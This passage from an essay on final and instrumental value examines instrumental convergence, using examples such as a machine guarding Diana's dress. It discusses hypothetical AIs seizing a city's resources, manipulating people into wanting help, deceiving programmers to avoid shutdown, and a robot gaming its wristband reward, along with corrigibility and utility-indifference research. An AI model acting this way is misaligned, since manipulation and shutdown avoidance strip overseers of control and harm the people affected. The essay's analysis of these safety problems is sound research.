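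Tucker thinks the dress fails all of these tests because its value depends on the value of Diana's life and actions. If she had been a villain, her dress would not have had the same value. On this view, the dress has value because her life and actions do, people should care about it because they should care about her life, and it adds to the value of the world only through her.

The obvious way to count the dress as finally valuable is to require only that its value not depend *entirely* on the value of other things. Tucker replies that a knife would then count too, since its usefulness depends partly on the shape of its blade.

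According to Tucker, the mistake was to assume that anything people value as more than a means must be an end. Being a good toaster, for example, is neither an instrumental nor a final value. The dress has sentimental value, roughly the capacity to stir people's feelings. Sentimental value exists for some people and not others, whereas Tucker takes final value to be impartial.

The argument assumes that every "because" expresses the same relation, so that they can all be chained together. A man might love a friend because she is kind to her patients, and her kindness might matter because the patients matter. It doesn't follow that he loves her for the patients' sake. The reason he cares about her is different from what he cares about, and the same could be true of the dress. Tucker also concedes that it is unclear how the argument applies to O'Neill's untouched forest, whose value does not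 seem to derive from the value of anything else, though he is confident that some other argument would deal with it.

An agent could in any case value the dress the way Tucker describes. He agrees that Diana's admirers see it as more than a means. They might then value it derivatively, as Rudolph values his wedding ring. If so, they might stop caring about it on learning that Diana was a villain or that the dress was a fake. Until then, they have the same reason to protect it with locks and guards as someone who values it for its own sake.

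### Reducing the dress to a state of the world

Someone who thinks that all final value is intrinsic can also reply that the value belongs to the state of affairs in which this dress exists and was Diana's, rather than to the dress itself. Diana's ownership is part of that state of affairs, though it is external to the dress, so the state's value is intrinsic.

Parsons (2016), in *Intrinsic value and intrinsic properties*, similarly defines an object as valuable if it has some property such that it is good for there to be things with that property. Parsons shows that this has an odd consequence if the property can be any relation. Suppose it is good for there to be things made of chocolate. Then it is also good for there to be things that coexist with chocolate. Everything in a world with chocolate has that property, so everything in that world is valuable. Parsons concludes that when people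 call an object valuable, they usually have its intrinsic properties in mind. Someone who defends the dress's final value could instead conclude that, even when it is good that a certain kind of thing exists, we may not be able to tell from this which object anyone treasures.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen mainly object that the reduction reverses the order of explanation. If the wilderness's existence is good, it is good because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that people who treasure a thing always value its existence. Someone might want to preserve Diana's dress without thinking that the world is better for containing it. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who observes that a person who loves someone gravely ill may wish them a quick and merciful death. Similarly, a listener can think Bartók's fourth quartet better than his third without preferring that anyone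 play it.

Still, there are good reasons to want the reduction. Logicians have a well-developed theory of statements that begin "it is good that", and values are easier to add up if they all belong to states. The reduction also fits the idea that to be valuable is to be worth preferring, since someone who prefers an apple to an orange really prefers the state of having or eating the apple.

The order of explanation hardly matters for predicting behaviour. Even if the dress's survival is good only because the dress itself is good, someone who treasures the dress can still rank a world where it survives above a world where it burns. The power theorems and Tarsney's comparisons require only that ranking, so if the reduction works, the convergence argument applies unchanged to that person.

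Which state the agent wants matters more. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen list several candidates and doubt that one of them must be the right one. They mean this as an objection to the reduction, but the candidates would also lead to different behaviour.

| What a guardian of the dress might want | What power would let it do |
|---|---|
| The dress goes on existing | Protect it from moths, fires, thieves and wars |
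| Nobody wilfully destroys the dress | Protect it from vandals, but not from moths |
| The dress has belonged to Diana | Nothing useful, because nobody can change the past |

The philosopher Ingmar Persson suggested the last candidate, that the value belongs to the dress's having the property for which people value it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen find this strange, since people treasure the dress because of its history but don't usually think it's good that the dress had that history. An agent with only this end would have no reason to seek power or to save the dress from a fire.

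### Promoting, protecting and cherishing

If the reduction fails, an agent might respond to the dress in ways that don't amount to preferring one state to another. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen follow the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks that people should respond to different values in different ways. They should produce as much as possible of some valuable things, exemplify others in their own lives, and honour others by not violating them. On this view, people should protect a wilderness, and cherish and preserve the dress.

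Protecting something still involves making its survival more likely, which is a kind of promotion. Unlike the paperclip maximiser's kind, it has a limit, because nobody can do better than certain survival and a second dress doesn't count. Honouring a wilderness by staying out of it requires no power. Cherishing is harder to classify. A woman who cherishes her grandmother's dress will handle it gently and grieve if she loses it, but she may have no interest in doing everything that would improve its chances of surviving.

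An agent can therefore value something for its own sake without wanting power on its behalf. But the dress and the wilderness are poor examples, because power makes it easier to protect and preserve things.

### Does power promote most goals?

Sharadin demands an account of promotion because both premises of Bostrom's argument, as he reconstructs it, use the notion. The first premise is that agents have an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes their goals. The second is that trying to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal. It follows that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to try to acquire them. Sharadin accepts the first premise, so his verdict on the argument depends on the second.

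If promoting a goal means making it more likely, one has to ask: more likely than what? Sharadin goes through three possible baselines:

- *Doing nothing.* A job applicant will get the post unless she pesters the committee. Doing nothing is the only way for her to promote her goal, but it can't be better than itself.
- *Not doing the action in question.* She will get the post if she writes to the head of department, and if she doesn't, she will write to the dean and get it anyway. Writing to the head guarantees success but doesn't count as promoting it.
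- *The probability just before she acts.* She is already very likely to publish regularly, so her chance of tenure is about 0.91. Publishing only now and then would give her a chance of 0.75, and this counts as working against tenure, although never publishing would leave her with 0.001.

Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in contrast with some other action. Snedegar (2013), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, gives an example of a contrastive reason: a friend's birthday is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but not rather than a lemon cake. Philosophers still disagree about promotion. *On Promoting the Dead Certain* (2017), for instance, defends a probabilistic account against Sharadin and others in cases where a desire is certain to come true whatever the agent does.

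Bostrom's second premise looks less alarming once the contrast is explicit. Trying to acquire extreme resources *rather than none* does promote almost any goal. But Sharadin compares this to saying that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, which is worrying only if Brett has nothing else to eat. Society could even keep artificial agents from having to choose between extreme resources and none by giving them a basic income.

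It would be dangerous if almost every agent had a reason to acquire extreme resources *rather than moderate ones*, but Sharadin denies that they do. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class has a reason not to get too rich.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal better. Someone who wants to count all the sand on a beach promotes her goal each time she counts another grain. Owning a power station doesn't add to the count, so on this account having extreme resources promotes a goal only if the goal is partly about having them.

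This second account is little help in predicting what agents will do. Putting money aside doesn't in itself make the world more like one where you own a house, but people who want houses save up. If saving doesn't promote their goal, then agents do many things for the sake of their goals that don't promote them. As Sharadin acknowledges, supporters of the account usually also count raising the probability of success as promoting a goal, but that brings back the need for a contrast.

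The trouble with baselines also affects Bostrom's wording more than his idea. An agent can estimate how likely its goal is under each option and choose the best, as Tarsney's agents do, without deciding whether each option "promotes" the goal. If it can take nothing, a moderate amount or everything, and everything gives it the best chance, it will take everything, even though its choice wasn't limited to everything or nothing. In any case, contrastive reasons can't vary independently across different sets of alternatives, and *Contrastive reasons and promotion* is largely about how to constrain them.

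So the dispute is about whether extreme resources are better than moderate ones. Sharadin's examples are easy goals, such as buying gum, and humble goals, such as being middle-class. He contrasts them with Bostrom's open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi. He makes the good point that, for open-ended goals, *having* extreme resources may be better than having moderate ones, but *trying to get* them is harder and can go wrong in more disastrous ways. He would be happy to have millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them.

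Guarding a dress doesn't fit any of these types. There is only one dress to save, and a modest budget buys nearly all the protection it can get, so the goal isn't open-ended. But no budget can make the dress perfectly safe, so the goal isn't easy in the way that buying gum is.

### When a guardian would seize a city

A hypothetical machine guards Diana's dress. We give the dress's survival a value of 1 and its loss a value of 0. With an ordinary museum's resources, the dress survives with probability 0.98. If the machine seized the whole city's resources, it could build a better vault and keep every fire engine on standby outside, raising the probability to 0.99. Copies of the dress are worth nothing to the machine, so its only use for the city is to protect the original.

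Seizing the city therefore gains the machine 0.01. If it values only the dress, it will seize the city. A basic income would not prevent this, because the machine already has moderate resources and still wants the remaining 0.01.

But caring about almost anything else may be enough to stop the machine, as long as the seizure would damage that other value by more than 0.01 on the same scale. For example, a machine that would accept an extra one-in-fifty chance of losing the dress to avoid harming the townspeople gives their safety a weight of 0.02, so it leaves them alone. This agrees with Sharadin's suspicion that instrumental reasons to acquire extreme resources, where they exist, are usually very weak. The paperclip maximiser has much more to gain, because it can use each additional city to make more paperclips. The guardian could never gain more than 0.02, and after taking one city it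 has at most 0.01 left to gain from the rest of the universe.

The risk of failure also matters. Suppose the machine would lose the dress if it tried to take the city and failed. With a 2 per cent chance of failure, the dress's chance of survival would be 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.970, which is lower than if it stayed in the museum. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 1 per cent. The machine would therefore be dangerous if it were nearly certain to succeed, but a competent police force would deter it.

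Planning further ahead has the opposite effect, and might make a harmless guardian a threat. If the dress's chance of surviving a single year is 0.98 with the museum's resources and 0.99 with the city's, its chance of surviving a century is about 13 per cent with the museum's and about 37 per cent with the city's. A machine planning for a century would therefore gain about 0.23 by taking the city's resources, and a concern for the townspeople with a weight of 0.02 would no longer restrain it.

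Relational value also rules out copying, which is otherwise an easy alternative to gaining power. Someone who values a poem only for its words can print another copy and keep it in another town. If each copy has a 0.98 chance of surviving and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 0.9996. This is much better than the dress's guardian could do by taking over the city. But someone who treasures the poet's own manuscript can't protect it with copies and has to rely on vaults and guards.

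### Ends that other people can spoil

Nobody can change the fact that Diana owned the dress, so an agent that values it for that reason only needs to protect the dress itself. But a stamp's rarity depends on how many other copies exist, and a wilderness stays untouched only as long as people keep away. An agent that values things for relations like these last two has reasons to interfere with others that the paperclip maximiser lacks.

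Suppose that a collector's stamp is worth 1 to him if it is the only one and 1/2 if there is another. (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen remark that each of Napoleon's hats might be less valuable if many were still around.) He can then double the value of his stamp by burning the other one. According to WGBH's *The Twisty Tale of the World's Most Expensive Stamp* (2014), an anonymous accuser claimed that Arthur Hind, who had outbid King George V for the One-Cent Magenta of British Guiana, bought and destroyed a second one so that his would be the only one. Nobody has proved the accusation, but the motive is easy to understand. The paperclip maximiser would never have this motive, since a second paperclip doesn't make the first less valuable.

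The collector also has a reason to control anyone who could make more copies. Sherman asked a federal court to stop the Post Office from selling its deliberate misprints, but according to Time, collectors had bought some 320,000 of them before the order arrived. He only wanted to protect his money. Someone who loved the stamp for its rarity would have had the same reason to go to court and even more use for power over the printers.

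The guardian of an untouched wilderness gains by keeping people out because their absence is part of what it values, so more resources would not make it more tolerant of them. The paperclip maximiser harms people because they are in its way or made of useful atoms, and it might leave them alone if it could get what it needed more easily elsewhere. The guardian's behaviour is not an example of instrumental convergence, since an observer has to know what the guardian values to predict it, and the same is true of the collector who burns stamps.

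How far the guardian would go depends on which relation it cares about. If the land must never have been marked by human activity, evicting people from a town creates no new wilderness, so the guardian has a reason to defend the places that are still untouched but no reason to empty the rest. If the land must also be untouched by machines, the guardian can't put cameras or fences inside it and has to stop people at the border. If the guardian honours the wilderness only by keeping out of it, it won't stop anyone else from bulldozing the land.

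## A mink coat and Lincoln's pen: final value that depends on usefulness or another condition

People treasure some things partly because they are useful. This is a problem for exclusive labels, the view that nothing is both an end and a means. Princess Diana's dress is not an example, because its admirers don't treasure it for being useful.

Korsgaard's example is a mink coat. A coat seems to be a means if anything is, since nobody would have thought of making coats if people didn't feel the cold. But in a passage that Tucker quotes, she points out that people who want a mink coat won't swap it for a plastic parka that keeps them warmer. Someone might list the coat among the things he has always wanted, next to adventure, travel and peace of mind. People may also want handsome china and enamelled frying pans for their own sakes, but they wouldn't care about them if nobody needed to eat off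 a plate or fry an egg.

Refusing the parka matters because anything that does the same job can replace a mere means. *The Mark of the Instrumental* (2009) applies this test to personal relationships. Simon Keller had argued that relationships have only instrumental value, since an unhappy one that does nobody any good seems to have no value left, and there seems to be no reason to introduce two happy hermits if neither would benefit. The paper replies that a friendship might lose all its value when it stops doing good and still not be a mere means, because a new friend who did just as much good would not replace the old one.

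The parka is not a perfect test, since a mink coat also shows off its owner's wealth. An owner who cared only about warmth and showing off would refuse the parka but accept a warmer and more expensive sable. If he refuses the sable too, he probably wants the mink for its own sake. He then gives it final value on the condition that it is useful. The example does not show what he will do if the coat is about to become useless.

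Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, discusses the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which declared the slaves in the rebelling states free. Kagan suggests that the pen may now have value as an end, and that destroying it would make the world poorer, even though its important use was long ago. Most or all of this value would come from the pen's part in freeing the slaves, and without that history it would probably have none.

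Kagan concludes only that philosophers should leave open the possibility that a thing's value as an end sometimes depends on its value as a means. Tucker objects that such value is derivative and therefore not final, but as with the dress, an agent could guard the pen just as carefully whether its value is final or derivative. The pen's history, like the dress's, can't change, whereas the coat's owner has to worry that warm weather will make it less useful.

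Dorsey, in *Can instrumental value be intrinsic?*, also challenges the division, by arguing that instrumental value can be intrinsic. Philosophers commonly assume that it is extrinsic, because a tool's value depends on what it leads to. Dorsey analyses instrumental value as a disposition, roughly a readiness to produce something good in the right circumstances. Some dispositions depend only on a thing's internal properties. A glass is fragile because of its structure, even if it never leaves the cupboard, and a knife's disposition to cut bread may similarly depend only on its blade. A key is different, since it loses its power to open a door when someone changes the lock. If some means have intrinsic value, Moore's followers can't define ends as the things that have intrinsic value. This doesn't show that anyone wants a bread knife for its own sake, so on its own it makes no difference to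 what an agent will do.

### Valuing a tool in both ways

The convergence argument still worked for a paperclip maximiser that valued its oldest factory for its own sake, but such an attachment can change which tools a machine keeps. Suppose a machine owns a lathe that is worth 4 to it as a means and another 3 for its own sake. Someone offers a better lathe in exchange, worth 6 to the machine only as a means. A machine that valued lathes only as means would accept, but this one keeps the old lathe because it is worth 7 in total.

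The machine's attachment to the lathe may make it slightly less productive. But it still needs electricity to run the lathe, and it will do more to protect the lathe from thieves than it would if the lathe were only a tool. If it values power itself both as a means and as an end, it has two reasons to seek power, while the paperclip maximiser has only one.

### When the condition fails

A condition can make much more difference. Suppose the owner of the mink coat moves to Singapore. He might lose interest in the coat, or he might turn up the air conditioning so that he can wear it, and start looking for jobs in Norway. Either way, he valued the coat for its own sake only while it was useful. In the second case, he must also have wanted it to be useful.

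Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley's theory of desire helps to separate these attitudes. In *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), they argue that every desire has an object, which is what the person wants, and a condition under which the desire applies. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled, neither satisfied nor frustrated. A woman might want an ice cream this evening if she still feels like one. If she doesn't, she won't be disappointed to go without. McDaniel and Bradley compare this to a conditional bet, which is called off if its condition fails, so nobody wins or loses.

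Some desires that seem conditional in this way may not be. *Desires with Presuppositions* argues that someone who wants tea only if there is sugar more plausibly wants tea and sugar together, because a lack of sugar thwarts her desire and doesn't cancel it. The test is whether the outcome is bad from her own point of view. By this test, the man looking for jobs in Norway wants the coat and the cold together. Similarly, someone who wants Bob to be happy, but not if it takes a billion deaths, still wants Bob to be happy, because the deaths outweigh the desire without cancelling it.

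Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, doubts that we need a special category for cancelled desires. Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and then eats anyway so as not to offend his host. McDaniel and Bradley think it would be wrong to say that the meal satisfied his earlier desire, or that going to bed without eating would have frustrated it. Shaw replies that "satisfied" has more than one meaning. What Tom wanted came true when he ate, but the meal can't have brought his desire to its normal end, because the desire had already gone. Separating these meanings removes the puzzle, and with it a main reason for giving every desire two parts.

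Both sides can agree that Tom stops looking for food when he loses his appetite. The convergence argument depends instead on how Tom, while he is still hungry, feels about losing it. Wittgenstein mocked the idea that whatever ends a desire must be what the person wanted. If a man wants an apple and a punch in the stomach takes away his appetite, it doesn't follow that he wanted the punch.

An agent that calculates needs a number for a cancelled desire. The obvious choice is zero, with a positive number for a satisfied desire and a negative one for a frustrated desire. *Desires with Presuppositions* mentions a similar scheme as an option for utilitarians. Under this scheme, an agent that wants the highest total would rather satisfy a desire than have it cancelled, just as a gambler who is sure to win doesn't want the bet called off. A comment under the post suggests more broadly that anyone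 with a conditional desire would have this preference. If so, an agent that expects to satisfy its desire has a reason to make sure the condition holds.

### Persuading someone to want help

Suppose a machine values helping people for its own sake, but only if they want help. Helping a man who wants it is worth 10. If the machine leaves him alone, there is a 0.3 chance that he will want help. The machine can instead try to persuade him to want it, which raises the chance to 0.9 but subtracts 1 from the total value.

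If helping him against his wishes and doing nothing are both worth 0, then not trying to persuade him has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Persuading him has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so the machine will persuade him. The condition was supposed to make the machine respect people's wishes, but it has given the machine a reason to change them.

Now suppose the machine also scores 10 if the man doesn't want help and it leaves him in peace. Leaving him alone is then worth 10, because the machine scores 10 whatever he decides. Persuading him is worth only 9, because persuasion still lowers the score by 1, so the machine leaves him alone.

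A removal firm and a good neighbour differ in a similar way. The firm earns money only when people want its help, so it advertises. A neighbour who has promised to carry boxes for anyone who needs help is just as happy if nobody needs it.

The result is different again if the machine can't influence the condition. Suppose it values helping people only if they would have wanted help without any persuasion. Persuading the man would waste effort because it can't change whether he meets that condition, just as nobody can change the history of Lincoln's pen.

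| What the machine values | Leaving him alone | Persuading him |
|---|---|---|
| Help that he wants when it arrives | 3 | 8 |
| Help that he wants, with the same score if he wants none | 10 | 9 |
| Help that he would have wanted without persuasion | 3 | 2 |

The machine values help conditionally in every row, but it tries to persuade him only in the top one.

The two scores don't have to be exactly equal. If the machine scores *x* when the man wants no help, persuading him gains it 0.6 × (10 − *x*) points and loses it 1 point, so persuasion is worthwhile only if *x* is below about 8.3. But if *x* were above about 13.3, the machine would give up 1 point to make certain that he didn't want help, if it could.

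### Making a machine indifferent

AI safety researchers have studied this problem because they want machines that people can switch off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) considered an agent that pursues its ordinary goal unless its programmers press a shutdown button, in which case it gets a fixed reward for shutting down. They proved that if this reward is too low, the agent will sacrifice some of its ordinary goal to make the programmers less likely to press the button, for instance by deceiving them. If the reward is too high, it will make a similar sacrifice to get them to press it, and might deliberately do something harmful to alarm them. If the agent values shutting down and carrying on equally, it has no reason to make either more likely.

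Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already proposed a general way to make the two cases equal. Take an event that can turn out in two ways, and let *E*₁ and *E*₀ be the sets of possible worlds that share the same history up to the event but in which it turns out differently. The agent's utility stays the same for the worlds in *E*₀. For each world *w* in *E*₁, Armstrong replaces the original utility *u*(*w*) with

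*v*(*w*) = *u*(*w*) − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀)

Here *U*(*E*₁) and *U*(*E*₀) are the probability-weighted average utilities of the two sets. In the helping example, the average is 0 if the man doesn't want help and 10 if he does, so the correction adds 10 to every world where he doesn't. An engineer with access to the utility function could in principle apply this correction without understanding the agent's goals.

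Armstrong imagines an AI with explosives attached to it and a guard watching with a finger on the detonator. If the AI wanted to turn against people, it would normally take control of the detonator first. An indifferent AI, which regards being blown up as no worse than succeeding, would probably not bother, because taking the detonator would complicate its plan. The guard could then destroy it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show how a machine can go wrong without such a correction. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the customers are adults, and two-thirds of all customers look like they belong to their actual age group. A human checks the robot's decision one time in a hundred. The robot loses a point for asking to see ID, and also when the human check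 finds a mistake. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without.

The robot gives everybody a wristband because it can then expect 0.99 points per customer, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look like adults. Like the machine that persuades people to want help, it creates the condition for its own reward.

In one of several remedies Armstrong and O'Rourke describe, the reward for serving a drink depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID. The robot can't influence that, so it goes back to giving wristbands only to people it classifies as adults. But people may want the robot to respond to the actual wristband. If a guard took a wristband away from a drunk adult, this robot would still be rewarded for serving him. A machine that valued only the help people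 would have wanted without persuasion would have a similar fault, since it would ignore a man's change of mind after good advice.

Another remedy adjusts the robot's reward when it moves from the door to the bar, adding the reward it could have expected from continuing to assess people's ages and subtracting what it can expect from serving drinks. The robot then gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands, but once it is at the bar it still serves anyone who has one.

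### Indifference is not respect

The indifferent helper leaves the man alone only because persuading him has a downside. Without that downside, it would have no reason to choose either way, and if it gained 0.1 from the conversation, it would persuade him to get that 0.1. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) criticises indifference to shutdown as brittle for similar reasons. An agent will let people switch it off if avoiding the button is slightly worse for it, but the incentive to avoid the button doesn't always disappear, and if the agent is exactly indifferent, its choice is often undefined.

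An indifferent machine also has no reason to protect a person's ability to decide. It gains nothing by breaking the telephone the man would use to refuse its help, but it has no reason to repair the telephone either. *Human Control* (2023) shows that indifference can keep an agent responsive to shutdown instructions, but only under certain assumptions, including that the human stays vigilant and can still shut down the agent and any further agents it builds.

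Soares and colleagues distrust the seemingly simpler fix of penalizing the machine for persuading people. In the example, any total penalty above 6 would be enough to prevent persuasion, but they object that the machine would still have an incentive to make the man want help. It would look for a method the penalty didn't cover, such as hiding his glasses. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread, where it competes with the heater. They would prefer a machine without the incentive.

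The correction has problems of its own. The reference entry *utility indifference* on the forum LessWrong discusses a version in which the correction equals the difference between the best the agent could expect from one goal and the best it could expect from the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein argued that this version is flawed. One problem is that the correction subtracts one of the agent's own goals, which can reward the agent for making things worse.

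Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a machine might obey a request to shut down without any such correction. Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and would prefer to eat it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a machine might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if asked. The request would also be evidence of danger, since people who urgently ask a machine to stop may know about something it has missed.

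This explains why a machine would obey a request, but not necessarily why it would let anyone make one. A dog that prefers eating in peace to obeying has a reason to eat behind a bush, where it is less likely to be given a command. A machine that treats requests as useful evidence about danger has a reason to let people make them. But if its only goal is to avoid disobeying, it may do better by preventing requests.

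Indifference can also make a machine less useful. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In one example, an agent collects coins on a small grid and can press a button to extend its time from two steps to five. The trained agents choose at random between the two lengths, then collect as many coins as they can in the time they have. Thorstad objects that they would still choose at random even if the extra steps let them collect far more coins. Similarly, the indifferent helper wouldn't accept a loss of 1 to tell the man its help was available, even if he would be delighted to hear it.

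Researchers are still looking for better methods. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that can apply to any goal and is meant to produce an agent that shuts down on command and neither prevents nor causes that command. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem, but its source for this is the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, which is weak evidence against a method published ten years later.

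### Power over the condition

Persuading one man requires little power, but a machine that wants its condition to hold may try to persuade many more people. Complete control over what he wants would raise the expected value of helping him from 3 to 10. With a million people like him, such control would be worth up to 7 million, before subtracting the value of the resources used to get it. The indifferent machine would gain nothing from this control. It would still want a van if it needed one to carry people's boxes, because indifference removes only its reason to control what they want.

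Both machines value helping for its own sake under the same condition, so knowing that an agent values something in this conditional way is not enough to predict whether it will seek this kind of power. An observer also has to know how the agent ranks outcomes where the condition fails against outcomes where it holds.

The ranking matters especially when the condition is usefulness, as it is for Korsgaard's coat, because a tool stays useful only while somebody has the problem it solves. Suppose a lighthouse keeper loves his lighthouse for its own sake, but only while ships need it. He can welcome satellite navigation if his love would just end when the need did, but if he wants ships to keep needing the lighthouse, he has a reason to jam the satellites.

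## A cook's subgoals and a miser's money: value passed from ends to means

People come to value many things derivatively, through a link to something they already care about. The lighthouse keeper presumably tended his lamp for the sake of the ships long before he loved the lighthouse. A cook wants cocoa to bake a cake, and a miser, at first, wants money for what it will buy. The cook loses interest in the cocoa if nobody wants the cake any more, but the miser still wants money when there is nothing left that he wants to buy.

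The convergence argument is about what agents want as a means to something else, so it seems to describe the cook. But wanting cocoa as a means also makes her considerate towards anyone who shares her kitchen, and some AI researchers hope to build machines that want everything this way. The miser suggests a less hopeful possibility, that an agent which pursues money or power for long enough will end up wanting them for their own sake, whatever its original goal was.

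### Why a cook doesn't wreck the kitchen

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, imagine someone who cares about nothing except baking one chocolate cake. He has no cocoa powder, so he goes to the supermarket for some. He would mind a great deal if the oven melted while he was there, but not if it melted ten minutes after the cake came out. He would also mind smashing the eggs or spilling the milk as he rushed out of the door. Unlike his goal of baking the cake, his subgoal of getting cocoa has implicit limits, because he won't pursue it in ways that ruin his other preparations.

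As Arbital notes, an event's instrumental value depends on what happens later, so adding up instrumental values can count the same value more than once. Suppose the cake is worth 10 and needs cocoa, eggs, milk and an oven. If the baker lost any one of the four, he would lose the full 10, so each seems to be worth 10, but together they are worth 10, not 40. Any three are worth nothing without the fourth, so he has no reason to protect the cocoa by giving up the oven.

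Wentworth and Lorell then move the cook to a large restaurant, where he cares only about the restaurant's long-term success. Baking a chocolate cake for a customer is now a subgoal. He doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools that any likely dish might need. He also has reason to be predictable and keep his colleagues informed. If he uses some of the eggs, he has to leave the rest where they will look, or tell them where the eggs are.

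Suppose the cook can either use the last three eggs for his cake or send out for more, which costs the restaurant 1. There is a 0.4 chance that a colleague will need those eggs for a dish worth 5 when it is too late to buy any. Using them has an expected loss of 0.4 × 5 = 2, which is more than 1, so he sends out for more. If the cake were his final goal, he would ignore the colleague's dish and take the eggs.

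Nearly every dish in the restaurant requires clean plates, counter space and money. A cook who cared only about his own cake might grab as much of these as he could. According to Wentworth and Lorell, a cook who cares about the restaurant will instead make sure his colleagues can get them, and will wipe down a counter for someone else when he is the best person to do it.

The cook is considerate only towards the people he works with. Wentworth and Lorell accept that he might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would share wire among its thousand robots, label the shelves and leave tools where the next robot could find them, but it would still take wire from everybody else. Power would help the restaurant, so the cook would pursue it for the restaurant's sake, and he might want a great deal of it if success has no upper limit. Friendly subgoals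 are therefore no objection to the convergence argument as long as they serve a final goal that leaves out most people's interests.

### An agent with nothing but subgoals

Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether an AI needs a final goal at all. If plates, counters and money are the only things that nearly all cooks need, someone who avoids depriving others of them will seldom get in anyone's way, even without knowing what the others are making. An AI could apply the same policy to the whole world. They hope such an AI would be corrigible (roughly, that it would let people correct it or switch it off) and would keep its actions easy to predict and inspect. They suggest looking for the implicit limits that appear when one breaks many kinds of problem into parts, and training a system to solve problems alongside many copies of itself.

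Bostrom starts from the same observation, that very different goals require the same means. He infers that agents will compete for those means. Wentworth and Lorell infer that an agent could avoid harming almost anyone by leaving those means available.

A commenter on the proposal predicted that such an agent would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and asked whether people would get to spend the money it held. The reply was that the agent would build these things only where they didn't interfere with other plans, and would make them easy for others to use. This is reassuring if the agent already gives weight to other people's plans. The cook does so because his colleagues' plans serve the restaurant, and the same commenter noted that people who know they share an end will cooperate anyway. Without that shared end, it is unclear why the cook should accommodate his colleagues'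 plans, for example by putting the eggs back.

It is also unclear whose plans should count. Another commenter remembered camping in the woods when a friend began playing dance music at full volume. The others thought this harmless because there was nobody for hundreds of metres, but the commenter worried about the squirrels and pigeons asleep in the trees. Cooks who keep a kitchen usable for each other do little to keep it liveable for cockroaches, although cockroaches need food and space too. An agent needs some way to decide whose plans count and how much. A list of commonly useful means doesn't provide one, and whatever does works like a final end. The proposal might still make the designers' job easier, because they might be able to describe that end much less precisely than they would have to describe everything people want.

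Some plans also deserve to fail. Burglars need money and freedom of movement as much as anyone, so a police officer has to deprive one person of useful means to protect another's. One critic argued that the idea fails in law enforcement and war, where each side gains by destroying what the other needs. Even without such conflict, a restaurant sometimes has to close for renovation, which stops every cook from cooking. The head chef can justify the closure by the restaurant's future success, but an agent without a final goal would have nothing to weigh against the lost weeks.

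A strict rule against obstructing anyone might prevent the agent from doing anything, because almost every action uses something that somebody else could want. A machine with a human supervisor could ask when an action looked unusual, but this agent need not have one. Prices would be more flexible than prohibitions. A commenter suggested that a single AI could coordinate its robots by setting internal prices for iron ore and robot-hours, and could charge itself for noise and pollution in the same way. But prices depend on what buyers want, and stable prices don't always exist. In an example from the same discussion, a rich person buys an exclusive handbag, and a poorer person buys one to look rich. The rich person then gives hers up because it is no longer exclusive, so the poorer person loses interest too, and the bag becomes exclusive again.

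If an agent has a limited number of goals and none of them is final, some must serve each other in a circle. A video-game player kills monsters to gain experience, and wants experience to get better at killing monsters. Something outside the circle, such as a desire for achievement, keeps the player going. Suppose nothing outside the circle gave either goal value. If killing monsters is worth exactly as much as the experience it brings, and experience is worth exactly as much as the killing it makes possible, then both could be worth 10, a million, or nothing. If each step passes on only nine-tenths of the value, both must be worth nothing, since zero is the only number equal to 0.81 times itself, and the player would have no reason to play.

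The machine that talked a man into wanting its help took none of his resources, so leaving people's plates and money alone doesn't protect what they want, either. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, treats the proposal as a way to limit an AI's impact, and objects that good advice and manipulation can't be told apart by their impact, because both change people's goals. Even a plain true fact can change people's goals a great deal.

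### Do subgoals stay subordinate?

So far the cook has wanted cocoa only for as long as he wanted a cake. Agents can work like this. People buy plane tickets, for example, because they want to go somewhere and expect the ticket to get them there. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, considers the argument that an organism would need a drive to buy tickets in order to end up on an aeroplane. People don't need such a drive, and it would be a nuisance, because it would make them buy tickets when they had no trip in mind.

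People usually drop a subgoal without thinking about it once it no longer serves their end. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* notes that people don't usually drive to the supermarket if they know the chocolate is gone, though it also describes the mind's way of keeping track of such things as rather ad hoc.

A subgoal would be more troublesome if it were something like an agent in its own right. *Managed vs unmanaged agency* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer plex, imagines a mind that wants caffeine and delegates getting coffee to a part of itself. The coffee machine is broken, so the mind settles for tea. It doesn't want the coffee-seeking part to keep pushing for a walk to the coffee shop or to sabotage the tea. Plex thinks that minds control such parts by restricting what the parts can consider and by being able to shut them down. On this view, calling a goal instrumental mostly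 means that the rest of the mind manages it closely, which is a matter of degree.

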